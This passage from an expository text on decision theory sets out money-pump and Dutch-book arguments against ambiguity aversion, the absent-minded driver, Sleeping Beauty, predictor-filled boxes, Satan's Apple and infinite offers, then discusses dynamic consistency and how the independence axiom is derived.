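These calculations assume Sam updates every probability in the set by conditionalization. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) describes this as the standard benchmark for people who use sets of probabilities, but points out that organisations often estimate a new set each time data arrive. Suppose a manager thinks the probability that demand is high is between 0.3 and 0.7. She then sees a signal that is four times as likely if demand is high as if it is low. Updating every probability gives a range from about 0.63 to 0.90. A venture that gains $100 if demand is high and loses $100 if it is low is then worth about $26 to her, so she would plan to take a safe $30 instead. If her successor sees the same signal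 but estimates a new range of 0.7 to 0.9, the venture is worth $40 to him, and he takes it.

The manager and her successor have the same attitude to ambiguity but different beliefs, as Carla and David did. Rosa and Sam don't differ in their beliefs either, since Rosa would update hers exactly as Sam does.

### A proof for any kind of ambiguity aversion

The problem that the dealer's scheme exploits extends beyond maxmin expected utility. Elga and Gustafsson prove that almost anyone with complete preferences who is sensitive to ambiguity has it, however they represent their uncertainty. They assume that the person's preferences are transitive as well as complete, both before and after learning something, and that preferences over outcomes don't change.

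Let H be a proposition about which the evidence is less ambiguous, such as that the coin lands heads, and let U be a more ambiguous one, such as that the ball is red. All bets pay the same prize if they win. The person is ambiguity-averse in Elga and Gustafsson's sense if, for some prize, they prefer

1. a bet on H to a bet on U, and
2. a bet against H to a bet against U.

The proof also needs a principle that they call Learning Elimination. Once someone has learnt E, how they compare two bets should depend only on what the bets pay if E is true. Suppose a lottery will draw a number from 1 to 500, and you learn that the number is either 5 or 18. To compare two lottery tickets, you then need to know only what they pay for 5 and for 18. (The principle doesn't apply if the person had treated E as negligible from the start.)

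Learning Elimination differs from the sure-thing principle, which concerns preferences before anyone learns anything. Ambiguity-averse people violate the sure-thing principle, so an argument that assumed that principle wouldn't persuade them. But several theories that reject the principle are compatible with Learning Elimination.

Let S be the proposition that H and U are either both true or both false. The table shows which bets win in each case.

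| | S: both true | S: both false | Not S: only H true | Not S: only U true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On H** | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| **On U** | Wins | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| **Against H** | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| **Against U** | Loses | Wins | Wins | Loses |

If S is true, a bet on H pays the same as a bet on U, and a bet against H pays the same as a bet against U. So by Learning Elimination, someone who learns that S is true is indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

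If S is false, a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H. What happens next depends on how the person would compare the bets against H and U after learning that S is false:

- Suppose they would prefer the bet against H. Then they would also prefer the bet on U to the bet on H. At the start they preferred the bet on H, but whatever they learn about S, they will like the bet on U at least as much.
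- Suppose they would like the bet against U at least as much as the bet against H. At the start they preferred the bet against H, but whatever they learn about S, they will like the bet against U at least as much.

In either case, the person can foresee that learning whether S is true will overturn one of their present preferences, whatever the answer. They cannot avoid this by treating S or "not S" as negligible. If they treated "not S" as negligible, they would be indifferent between bets on H and U, which contradicts condition 1. If they treated S as negligible, condition 1 would imply that they prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, which contradicts condition 2.

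### The three-node pump

Let X be the bet that the person prefers at the start, and Y the bet that they will like at least as much as X once they learn about S. Because they might then be indifferent between X and Y, they start the pump with X⁻, which is X minus a small fee. Whatever they learn about S, they will strictly prefer Y to X⁻.

At node 1, they can pay a further fee to end the process with X⁻⁻. If they refuse, they learn whether S is true. They can then swap X⁻ for Y, at node 2 if S is true and at node 3 if it is false. They would swap at either node, so refusing at node 1 leads to Y. If the fees are small enough, they still prefer X⁻⁻ to Y at node 1, so they pay, although they could have kept X⁻ by refusing every offer.

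For Rosa and Sam, X can be the ticket on heads and Y the ticket on red. With a fee of $1, the ticket on heads is worth $49 before the announcement and $29 after it, while the ticket on red is worth $30 throughout. Sam would take the ticket on red after either announcement, so Rosa would pay almost $19 more to prevent this.

Elga and Gustafsson describe one person choosing at all three nodes, but the pump works equally well on three people with the same preferences and beliefs. It requires no more trust between them than the Upfront Money Pump did. Swapping the roles of H and U extends the argument to people who seek ambiguity.

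### Earlier results about ambiguity

Ellsberg thought that ambiguity-averse people needn't be "throwing away utility". Several earlier results cast doubt on this, but they applied to fewer people or didn't show that foresight fails to prevent a loss.

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, considered theories that allow Allais's and Ellsberg's preferences by giving up independence. He proved that some ambiguity-averse people will make a series of choices leading to a lottery they ranked from the outset below something they could have guaranteed. According to Elga and Gustafsson, his proof assumes that people also have preferences over lotteries with externally fixed probabilities, and that even after a mistake they still trust themselves to choose rationally later. The three-node pump requires neither assumption.

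Elga and Gustafsson also discuss a 2009 example by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which an ambiguity-averse person makes choices that turn out worse, whatever happens, than other available choices. That person is naive, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein claimed that sophisticated choosers avoid the problem. Rosa is sophisticated, but she avoids the naive chooser's loss only by paying the dealer $5.

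Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved a result in 1993 about changes of plan instead of losses. They started from a modified version of Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility theory, without the sure-thing principle. They showed that anyone who satisfies these axioms and always still prefers their original plan after learning something must have beliefs that fit a single probability function. Ambiguity-averse people who satisfy the axioms must therefore sometimes want to change their plans. Under one of the axioms, the size of the prize doesn't affect which of two events you would rather bet on. The newer proof doesn't need this axiom, because conditions 1 and 2 have to hold for only one prize.

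The three-node pump still doesn't apply to everyone. Some people's preferences are incomplete when ambiguity is involved. Others care about ambiguity only when two options are otherwise equally good, and they wouldn't pay even a small fee to avoid it.

Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that their argument needs a companion result showing that suitable preferences without any sensitivity to ambiguity are safe from exploitation. If every preference led to exploitation, a money pump against ambiguity aversion would prove little. The proof about the siblings with the violin provides such a result for finite decision trees.

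### What Rosa's fee buys

Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that Rosa's refusal to hear free information need not be irrational in itself. They think people may reasonably care about chances for their own sake, and regard a half chance of something good as more than half as valuable as getting it for certain. Someone with this attitude prefers a known chance of 1/2 to a chance that might be high or low, and so has a reason to avoid information that would replace the known chance with an unknown one.

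Ellsberg's other well-known example shows how information can leave you knowing less about your chances. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is 1/3. But if you learn that the ball drawn isn't green, the chance that it is red could be anything from 1/3, if there are no green balls, to 1, if there are no black ones.

Bradley and Stefánsson respond to such cases by doubting a principle they call Reduction, rather than by concluding that people should ignore what they have learnt and stick to their original plans. Reduction requires people to rank a plan in the same way as a single bet with the same payoffs. Without it, Rosa could rank "hear the announcement and keep the ticket" below "keep the ticket and hear nothing". She could then say that her $5 bought something she couldn't have had for free, because refusing to pay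 would have meant hearing the announcement.

This is a good defence of someone who cares about the chances they face as well as about money, but a full description of each outcome for that person would have to include those chances. If Rosa and Sam care only about their balance, they lose nothing they value by hearing the announcement. The ticket would have paid the same amount whether or not they had heard it, and they have $5 less however the coin lands.

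## Expected utility maximisers who are exploited all the same

Olivia and Rosa paid the dealer because their preferences don't fit expected utility theory. The proof that the siblings with the violin were safe relied on their preferences, but it also assumed that each mover knows what has already happened, that the probabilities in the tree don't depend on what the movers plan to do, and that the tree is finite. People with one shared utility function and the same starting beliefs can still lose money if any of these assumptions is false.

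### A driver who can't tell two junctions apart

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

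He therefore can't plan to do different things at the two junctions. If he plans to exit he gets 0, and if he plans to continue he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest when *p* is 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3.

The driver could also be a group of people. Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which an organisation has many agents who share the same interests and act at different times. The organisation may have to give them all the same instructions because they can't easily communicate.

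### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose the driver has settled on 2/3 and reaches a junction. He always reaches the first junction, and he reaches the second on two trips out of three. So over many trips, three out of every five junctions he visits are first junctions, and he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first one now. If he reconsiders *p* for this junction and any later one, he expects

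3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − *p*) + *p*).

This is highest when *p* is 1/3. Keeping to 2/3 would give him 1.6, while switching to 1/3 seems to give him 1.8. But at the bar he would have valued a plan to continue with probability 1/3 at only 1.

He still wants what he wanted at the bar, and he always knew he would reach a junction. Yet his estimate of the payoff from keeping to his plan has risen from 4/3 to 1.6. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, note that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

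A driver who switches to 1/3 will want to switch again. Continuing with probability 1/3 makes him more likely to be at the first junction, and the same calculation then gives 1/2. The only probability he would not want to revise is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when assessed at the bar. If the payoffs are in dollars, a driver who foresees his second thoughts would pay up to about 15 cents for a device that fixes the probability at 2/3, even though he could have followed that plan for free.

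The puzzle is sharper if he can't randomise. He plans to continue, so at a junction he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting has an expected payoff of 2, while continuing gives him 1. But if he would exit now, he would also have exited at the first junction, so this must be the first junction and he should continue.

### The reply of Aumann, Hart and Perry

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. They hold that the driver can decide only what to do at the junction where he is, and that he should coordinate his choices at the two junctions only while he is still planning. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, for example, he should treat that probability as fixed when he decides what to do at this one.

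| | If this is the first junction (3/5) | If this is the second (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| **Continue** | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. No other probability passes this test. If he expected to continue more often than that at the other junction, he should exit at this one, and if less often, he should continue. The calculation that gave 1/3 assumed he could change his choice at both junctions at once, although he would have forgotten his decision at the first by the time he reached the second.

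Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) respond in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that this is a plausible way to reason, but not the only one. The driver will face exactly the same situation at the second junction, so they see no compelling reason for him to treat a change of mind now as a single event that is no evidence of what he will do then.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the problem's description of two decisions as if they were one. He would replace the driver with two agents, each equally likely to choose first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that two agents, unlike the driver, can follow different strategies. Suppose one agent, Tara, always continues and the other, Victor, always exits. They get 4 if she is first and 0 if he is, so their expected payoff is 2. The forgetful driver can't do as well, because he has no names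 by which to assign different actions to his two decisions.

A plan can also pass Aumann and colleagues' test without being the best one, as Wei Dai notes in a post that shares the title *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. A driver who expects to exit at every junction concludes that he is at the first. He prefers to exit there for 1, because if he continued he would take the second exit and get 0. But he would get 2 by always continuing. Iris and Jack had the same problem when each pressed Low because the other would.

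The driver loses because he doesn't know whether he has already passed a junction. If he knew, he would continue at the first, exit at the second and get 4.

### Betting against Sleeping Beauty

Another well-known case of forgetting involves bets. On Sunday, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then give to heads?

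Halfers say that when Beauty wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and so has learnt nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, sides with the halfers and argues that counting wakings confuses an event's weight with its probability. If a game pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails, a third of the winnings come from heads in the long run, even though the probability of heads is 1/2.

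In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the question with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes the bets. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 on tails. At each waking, he sells her a $10 ticket that pays $20 on heads.

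| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunday's ticket** | −$15 | +$15 |
| **Monday's ticket** | +$10 | −$10 |
| **Tuesday's ticket** | Not offered | −$10 |
| **Total** | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer regards each ticket as fair and would buy them all on slightly better terms. A thirder buys Sunday's ticket but refuses the others, which she thinks are worth only $6.67 each. On Sunday, Beauty wants her waking selves to refuse, since buying at every waking has an expected value of −$5. If she expects them to buy, the bookmaker can charge her $4 to stay away.

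Piccione and Rubinstein had already described a similar danger as a sort of money pump. In their example, someone reaches a point once or twice, with equal probability, and can't tell the visits apart. If he reasons like a halfer, he will accept a bet that gains $1.10 if there is only one visit and loses $1 if there are two. Since he accepts it on every visit, he is equally likely to win $1.10 or lose $2.

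### What Beauty's choice tells her

Hitchcock's bets don't work against every halfer. Causal decision theorists judge an option by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theorists judge it by what they would expect if they learnt that they had chosen it. If Beauty buys a ticket when she wakes, that is strong evidence that she also buys one on any other waking. An evidential halfer therefore counts the loss on tails twice and expects ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5 from buying, so she would refuse, as Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out.

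According to Conitzer, Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books of this kind. Thirders give more probability to the case with two wakings, while evidential halfers count what happens in that case twice, which has the same effect on their bets. But the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

Conitzer describes a variant without this feature. Beauty wakes on both days, again without remembering Monday on Tuesday. One coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black. A second coin determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, there are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's was black. So the probability that the second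 coin landed "opposite" is 2/3, and it is hard to see how halfers and thirders could disagree about this.

On Sunday, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". In every white or black room, he offers her a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if that coin lands "opposite". If it lands "grey", she gains $22 and loses $24, a net loss of $2. If it lands "opposite", she loses $20 and gains $9 twice, which is also a net loss of $2.

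A causal decision theorist refuses the second kind of ticket, because 2/3 × $33 is only $22. But an evidential decision theorist in a white room treats buying as evidence that she also buys in a black room, where her situation is the same. She expects 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she buys. According to Conitzer, her mistake is to rely on a biased selection of black rooms. A ticket bought in a black room loses only if the other room is grey, and she has ruled that out by seeing white.

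Causal thirders escape both bookmakers, so these bets seem to favour them. Zhang draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for Beauty's situation and that thirders are therefore open to a Dutch book.

### Whether the wakings share a goal

Beauty's losses matter only to someone who adds up the results of all her bets. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows that the right price for a bet depends on how much her selves care about one another. Suppose that at each waking she can spend £*x* on a coupon that pays £1 on tails.

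If all her selves want money for a single cause, the gain on tails counts twice. On Sunday, the expected gain from a plan to buy is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below 67 pence. An evidential thirder would go too far and pay up to 80 pence, because she both thinks tails more likely and counts the result twice. But suppose Beauty's selves care about their average welfare. The gain on tails then counts only once, and she should buy only below 50 pence.

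The selfish case is easiest to see in a version without sleep, where a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are equally likely to be created on heads. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself, she has a 1/4 chance of existing alone and losing *x*, and a 1/2 chance of existing alongside Snow White and gaining 1 − *x*, so she breaks even at 67 pence. But if she thinks that whoever exists on heads counts as herself, because that person has the same mind, she has a 1/2 chance of losing *x* and breaks even at 50 pence.

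Selfish copies are like Anna and Ben with the $10 note. Each thinks "everything to me", but they disagree about who should get it. Armstrong points out that arguments like Hitchcock's make a hidden assumption about how much the copies value one another, and he concludes that we can't use such bets to determine what probability Beauty should give to heads.

This seems right about the probability, but it doesn't protect Beauty from exploitation if her selves share one goal. They have the same utilities and started with the same beliefs on Sunday. Hitchcock's bookmaker can still profit from causal halfers because a waking Beauty, like the driver, can't tell whether she has already had a turn.

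### Boxes filled by a predictor

Other schemes work on people with perfect memories. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theorists take one box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theorists take both, because taking the extra $1,000 won't change what is in the opaque box.

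In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists tend to end up with less money, but they can say that the predictor rewards people who choose differently. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) designed a case where causal decision theorists lose money they could have kept by declining to take part.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them think her prediction has a 0.75 chance of being right. The chance that the box he buys contains money is therefore 0.25, and on average he loses

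$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

A causal decision theorist buys a box anyway. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the second with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>. These add up to 1 + *p*<sub>0</sub>, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He thinks his choice can't change what is in that box, so he expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying it. He knows in advance that he will regret the purchase as soon as he has paid.

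The seller seems to know more than the buyer, which would make this a poor test of the buyer's rationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer deal with this by having someone else make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller never looks inside them.

### A couple who pay to avoid the boxes

So far the buyer loses only on average. The loss becomes certain if the predictor fills the boxes on Sunday and the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version in which the buyer's wife answers Monday's offer. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and are both causal decision theorists.

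The wife knows that her husband will buy a box on Tuesday. She can't control his choice, so she treats it like any other event and thinks there is a three in four chance that the box he picks will be empty. Buying it would cost them $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. They would have lost nothing if she had refused and he had bought neither box.

An evidential decision theorist in her place would also pay if she knew that he would follow causal decision theory on Tuesday. So his way of choosing creates the problem. He and his wife agree about everything on Monday. But on Tuesday he thinks at least one of the boxes has a probability of at least 1/2 of containing money, while she thinks the box he will buy has a probability of only 1/4.

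### How causal decision theorists can respond

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which answers the objection that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If her prediction has a 0.55 chance of being right, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects a net gain of at least 5 cents from buying one of them, but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a computer program that has played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost.

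The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box and make a profit on average. But if the seller can see him do this, she can remove the money from both boxes whenever he does. Tossing the coin would then be worse than buying nothing, so he goes back to picking a box himself.

A defender of causal decision theory could instead accept the loss and say that people reasonably see a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to taking one box before the predictor acts, because that would affect what goes into it, but would take both afterwards. If both boxes are transparent, evidential decision theorists would likewise pay to commit to taking one box, but take both once they have seen the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in these cases something happens between the two decisions that explains the change. In their own case, the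 predictor has finished by Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday.

They also consider a version of causal decision theory that chooses a whole plan at the start and follows it. Someone who did this would refuse to pay on Monday, because planning to buy nothing is better than planning to pay $0.20. But planning ahead makes no difference if there is only one choice, so this person would still buy a box if the seller simply offered the boxes on Tuesday. It is also unclear what the plan would be for a couple who each make one choice.

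Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends causal decision theory in a similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. Someone can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one box if it predicted that they would take the other, or $50 in each if it predicted that they would take the envelope. The boxes contain $100 in total, so a risk-neutral causal decision theorist always values at least one of them at $50 or more and leaves the envelope. In a later version by Spencer, the theorist can take $35 to avoid the choice, and does so because they expect to pick an empty box.

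Solomon answers that a causal decision theorist may be risk-averse. Suppose they weigh chances much as Olivia and Peter do, by squaring them, and think there is a 1/2 chance that the predictor expected them to take the envelope and a 1/4 chance that it expected them to take each box. They then value each box at only $31.25, so they take the envelope. Solomon doesn't insist that risk aversion is rational, but he thinks that even if it isn't, it may explain why taking the envelope seems so attractive.

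The same rule only partly protects a buyer against Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. If the buyer gives each box a 1/2 chance of containing money, he values it at −$1 + ¼ × $3 = −$0.25 and refuses. But if he is sure that he will refuse, he thinks the seller probably predicted this and filled both boxes. If he gives each box a 7/8 chance of containing money, he values it at about $1.30 after the price and wants to buy one.

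Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that the buyer could escape by following maxmin expected utility, as Rosa and Sam do. He then refuses, because each box is probably empty under one of the probability distributions he considers. But following that theory led Rosa to pay $5 to avoid an announcement, just as Olivia's way of weighing chances led her to pay to keep a ticket. So people who adopt either approach to protect themselves from the seller may become easier for other dealers to exploit.

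### Governments that agree about the goal

Ordinary people can also base their behaviour on what they expect others to do. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that, as a result, a government that chooses the best policy in each period may not achieve the best result overall. This can happen even if the government's objective never changes and everyone in it agrees on that objective and understands the effects of each policy.

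One of their examples is about houses on a flood plain. Suppose a developer from out of town can build there this year, and next year's town council will decide whether to build a levee. If the houses are there, a levee will cost the town $5 million and flood damage without one will cost $8 million, so the council will build the levee. The developer makes $2 million if buyers expect a levee and loses money if they don't. He predicts the council's decision, so he builds, and the town loses $5 million. If everyone had known that the council would refuse to build a levee, he would not have built the houses and the town would have lost nothing.

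The developer can exploit this by asking this year's council for $3 million to go away. The council pays, although both councils want the same thing for the town. This year's council could have kept the flood plain empty for free if next year's council had been certain to refuse.

In the proof about the violin, the chance that it was Italian didn't depend on how Grace planned to sell it. The siblings could therefore find the best plan by making the best choice after each possible report. This method fails when the plan itself changes how likely events are. A levee is the best choice once the houses are there, but a plan to build one leads people to build the houses. The husband's plan to buy a particular box makes that box likely to be empty, at least as his wife sees it on Monday.

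Kydland and Prescott's case is less puzzling than the couple's because the developer also makes choices and wants something different from the councils, whereas the couple's predictor needn't want anything. The council's known policy also clearly affects what the developer does, while causal decision theorists deny that the husband's choice affects the predictor's prediction.

### Satan's Apple

People with perfect memories who face no predictor can still lose if they get infinitely many offers. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She takes half as long over each decision as over the one before, so she finishes in a finite time. She likes every piece, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden.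 She would much rather stay than eat the whole apple.

Eve should apparently eat each piece, whatever she does with the others. If she eats only finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled. If she eats infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and is better off eating this one too. But if she follows this reasoning for every piece, she eats them all and is expelled.

All of Eve's time-slices rank the possible results the same way, and the ranking has no cycle. Suppose instead that the apple has 1,000 pieces and God will expel her only for eating all of them. After eating 999, she refuses the last, so she gets almost the whole apple and stays in the garden. With infinitely many pieces, there is no last time-slice who could refuse.

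She also has no best plan. Whatever finite number of pieces she plans to eat, she would do better to eat one more. This is true even if the later pieces are smaller. If the first piece is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, she can get as close to 1 as she likes without being expelled, but she can't reach it.

### The Infinite Money Pump

Gustafsson discusses a similar scheme as an objection to money-pump arguments. Someone who starts with A can swap it for A⁺ (A with some extra money), then swap A⁺ for A⁺⁺, which comes with more money, and so on forever. If they refuse an offer at any point, the trades stop and they keep what they have gained. But if they accept every offer, they must return all the money and pay a fee, which leaves them with A⁻. If perfectly reasonable preferences can lead to this, being exploitable seems a poor sign of irrationality.

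Gustafsson reports that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that someone who can't bind themselves to a plan or influence their later choices must accept every offer and end up with A⁻. On this view, expected utility maximisers can lose money without making any mistake.

Gustafsson replies by assuming, for contradiction, that rationality requires people to accept every offer. Someone considering the first offer could then predict that they would accept all the rest, so accepting it would lead to A⁻. Refusing it would leave them with A, which they prefer, so accepting would be irrational. Rationality therefore can't require them to accept every offer. He argues that rationality can't even permit accepting every offer, using a more cautious form of backward induction. This form rules out an option if it might rationally lead to something worse than anything its rival might rationally lead to.

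The proof doesn't determine where they should stop. They could plan to stop after some enormous number of swaps, but when they got there they would have no reason to prefer that number to a larger one. Gustafsson tentatively suggests refusing the first swap and keeping A, because any other stopping point would be arbitrary. He accepts that this gives up a certain gain, but so would stopping anywhere else, and by refusing they avoid paying for something they could have kept for free.

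He also considers leaving the decision to chance. Someone who has the same small probability of refusing each offer is certain to stop eventually and keep some of the money, provided that they don't randomise again once a refusal comes up.

### Offers that continue after a refusal

Gustafsson's proof depends on a refusal ending the offers. In Satan's Apple, Satan keeps offering pieces after Eve refuses one. If she predicts that she will eat all the others, she expects to be expelled whether or not she eats the first. She therefore does better by eating it, and no contradiction follows.

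A dealer can use the same design to take money from an endless line of people who share a bank account. He offers the first person 50 cents, the second 25 cents, the third 12.5 cents and so on, whether or not earlier people accept. If infinitely many of them accept, they must pay him $10 from the account. Each person can see that accepting adds to the balance, whatever the others do. So they all accept, receive $1 in total and end up $9 poorer.

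Before he starts, the dealer can offer to cancel the scheme for $5. The first person predicts that the others will accept his offers, so the account will lose $9 if they turn down the cancellation and take the 50 cents, or $9.50 if they refuse both. So they pay the $5, although everyone could have kept the money by refusing every offer. Leaving each answer to chance wouldn't help either, because if each person independently has the same small probability of refusing, infinitely many will still accept.

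This casts doubt on Gustafsson's claim that foresight protects expected utility maximisers from endless offers. It may protect them when a refusal ends the series, but it doesn't seem to when the dealer can continue after a refusal. Their one reliable protection is that no real dealer can make infinitely many offers. He would have to set a finite limit, such as demanding the $10 if a thousand people accept. If everyone can see how many have already accepted, the person who would be the thousandth refuses, and the dealer loses almost a dollar.

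## What dynamic consistency requires

Before the wheel spun, Olivia and Peter both wanted to keep their lottery ticket if the wheel stopped on green, but once it did, they both wanted to sell. The dealer got his $1,000 because Olivia could foresee this change. Decision theorists call such a change a failure of dynamic consistency, and defenders of expected utility theory use such failures to argue against other ways of ranking prospects. Some critics answer that people like Olivia and Peter could stick to their plans.

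### Plans that stay best

A plan is best at the start if the movers rank no other plan above it. Movers are dynamically consistent in a decision tree if, whenever a best plan brings them to a choice node, the mover there ranks no other way of continuing above the rest of that plan. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen's shorter version, "consistency between planned choice and actual choice".

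McClennen's phrase is about choices and the longer definition is about preferences, which matters for sophisticated choosers like Olivia. She settles only on plans she expects Peter to carry out, so the couple always do what she planned. Bradley and Stefánsson define dynamic consistency by choices, so they would count the couple as consistent. By the definition used here the couple aren't consistent, because the plan they rank best at the start is to refuse the dealer and keep the ticket, and Peter would rather abandon that plan after green.

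People can have unchanging preferences without being dynamically consistent. Olivia and Peter never change how they rank prospects, and Nora never changed the weights she gave to today and tomorrow. A household can also be dynamically consistent while its preferences change. Constantine and Patience's household used a new rule each day when it shifted weight from him to her, as Millner and Heal proposed, but it still carried out its plan.

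Dynamically consistent decision makers can still be exploited. The siblings with cyclic preferences satisfy the definition trivially, because they have no best plan to abandon, yet the dean takes their $20. Laura and Mark also satisfy it if they plan to take the safari, because Mark never ranks anything above keeping it. But he may still pay $20 to swap back.

Nebout (2014), in *Sequential decision making without independence*, points out that economists also use "dynamic consistency" to mean not minding when an uncertainty is resolved. Someone who would rather get an exam result today than next week, even though they can't act on it, isn't consistent in that sense, but they may still carry out every plan they make.

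### Separability, reduction and consequentialism

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) define separability in *Are Bygones Bygones?* as the requirement that the mover at a node choose as they would if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole tree. After green, Peter should treat the dealer's offer as he would if he had just found the ticket in the street, regardless of whether he and Olivia ever planned to keep it.

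Reduction, the principle that Bradley and Stefánsson doubt, requires people to rank a plan at the start as they would rank a single prospect with the same chances of the same outcomes. Olivia relied on it when she treated the plan to keep the ticket as a 1/3 chance of $3 million.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, proposed a more demanding principle that he called consequentialism (not the moral theory). McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), reads it as requiring people's choices to lead to the same consequences in any two trees that make the same consequences available. Suppose the dealer lets Olivia and Peter choose once, before the spin, between a 1/3 chance of $3 million and a 2/3 chance of $1 million. They take the first. If he instead waits for green and then makes Peter his offer, they end up with the second. Hammond's principle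 rules out this difference, because both trees offer the same two prospects.

Separability makes a narrower comparison, between the last part of a tree and an identical tree standing alone. According to *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond's principle implies separability, reduction and dynamic consistency if it applies both to whole trees and to the parts that remain at later nodes. Confusingly, Bradley and Stefánsson use "Consequentialism" for separability alone.

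### Deriving independence

Together, the three principles imply the independence axiom, which Olivia and Peter violate. A*p*C denotes a prospect that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, where *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. Independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer A*p*C to B*p*C.

Suppose the movers have complete preferences and prefer A to B. They face a tree that starts with a chance node. With probability *p*, one of them chooses between A and B, and otherwise they all get C. They have two plans, "take A" and "take B".

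1. Suppose, for contradiction, that they don't prefer A*p*C to B*p*C. Because their preferences are complete, they rank B*p*C at least as high as A*p*C.
2. By reduction, they rank "take B" at least as high as "take A" at the start, so "take B" is a best plan.
3. By dynamic consistency, the mover who reaches the choice node doesn't rank taking A above taking B.
4. By separability, that mover ranks the two options as they would in a simple choice between A and B. But there they prefer A, which contradicts step 3.

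So they must prefer A*p*C to B*p*C. Gustafsson lists this version of independence as one of four axioms that together imply expected utility theory for prospects with finitely many outcomes. The others are completeness, transitivity and continuity. Continuity roughly means that no outcome matters infinitely more than another.

For Olivia and Peter, A is the sure $1 million, B is the even chance of $3 million, C is nothing and *p* is 2/3. They satisfy reduction and separability, so the proof fails for them at step 3.

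### Which principle to give up

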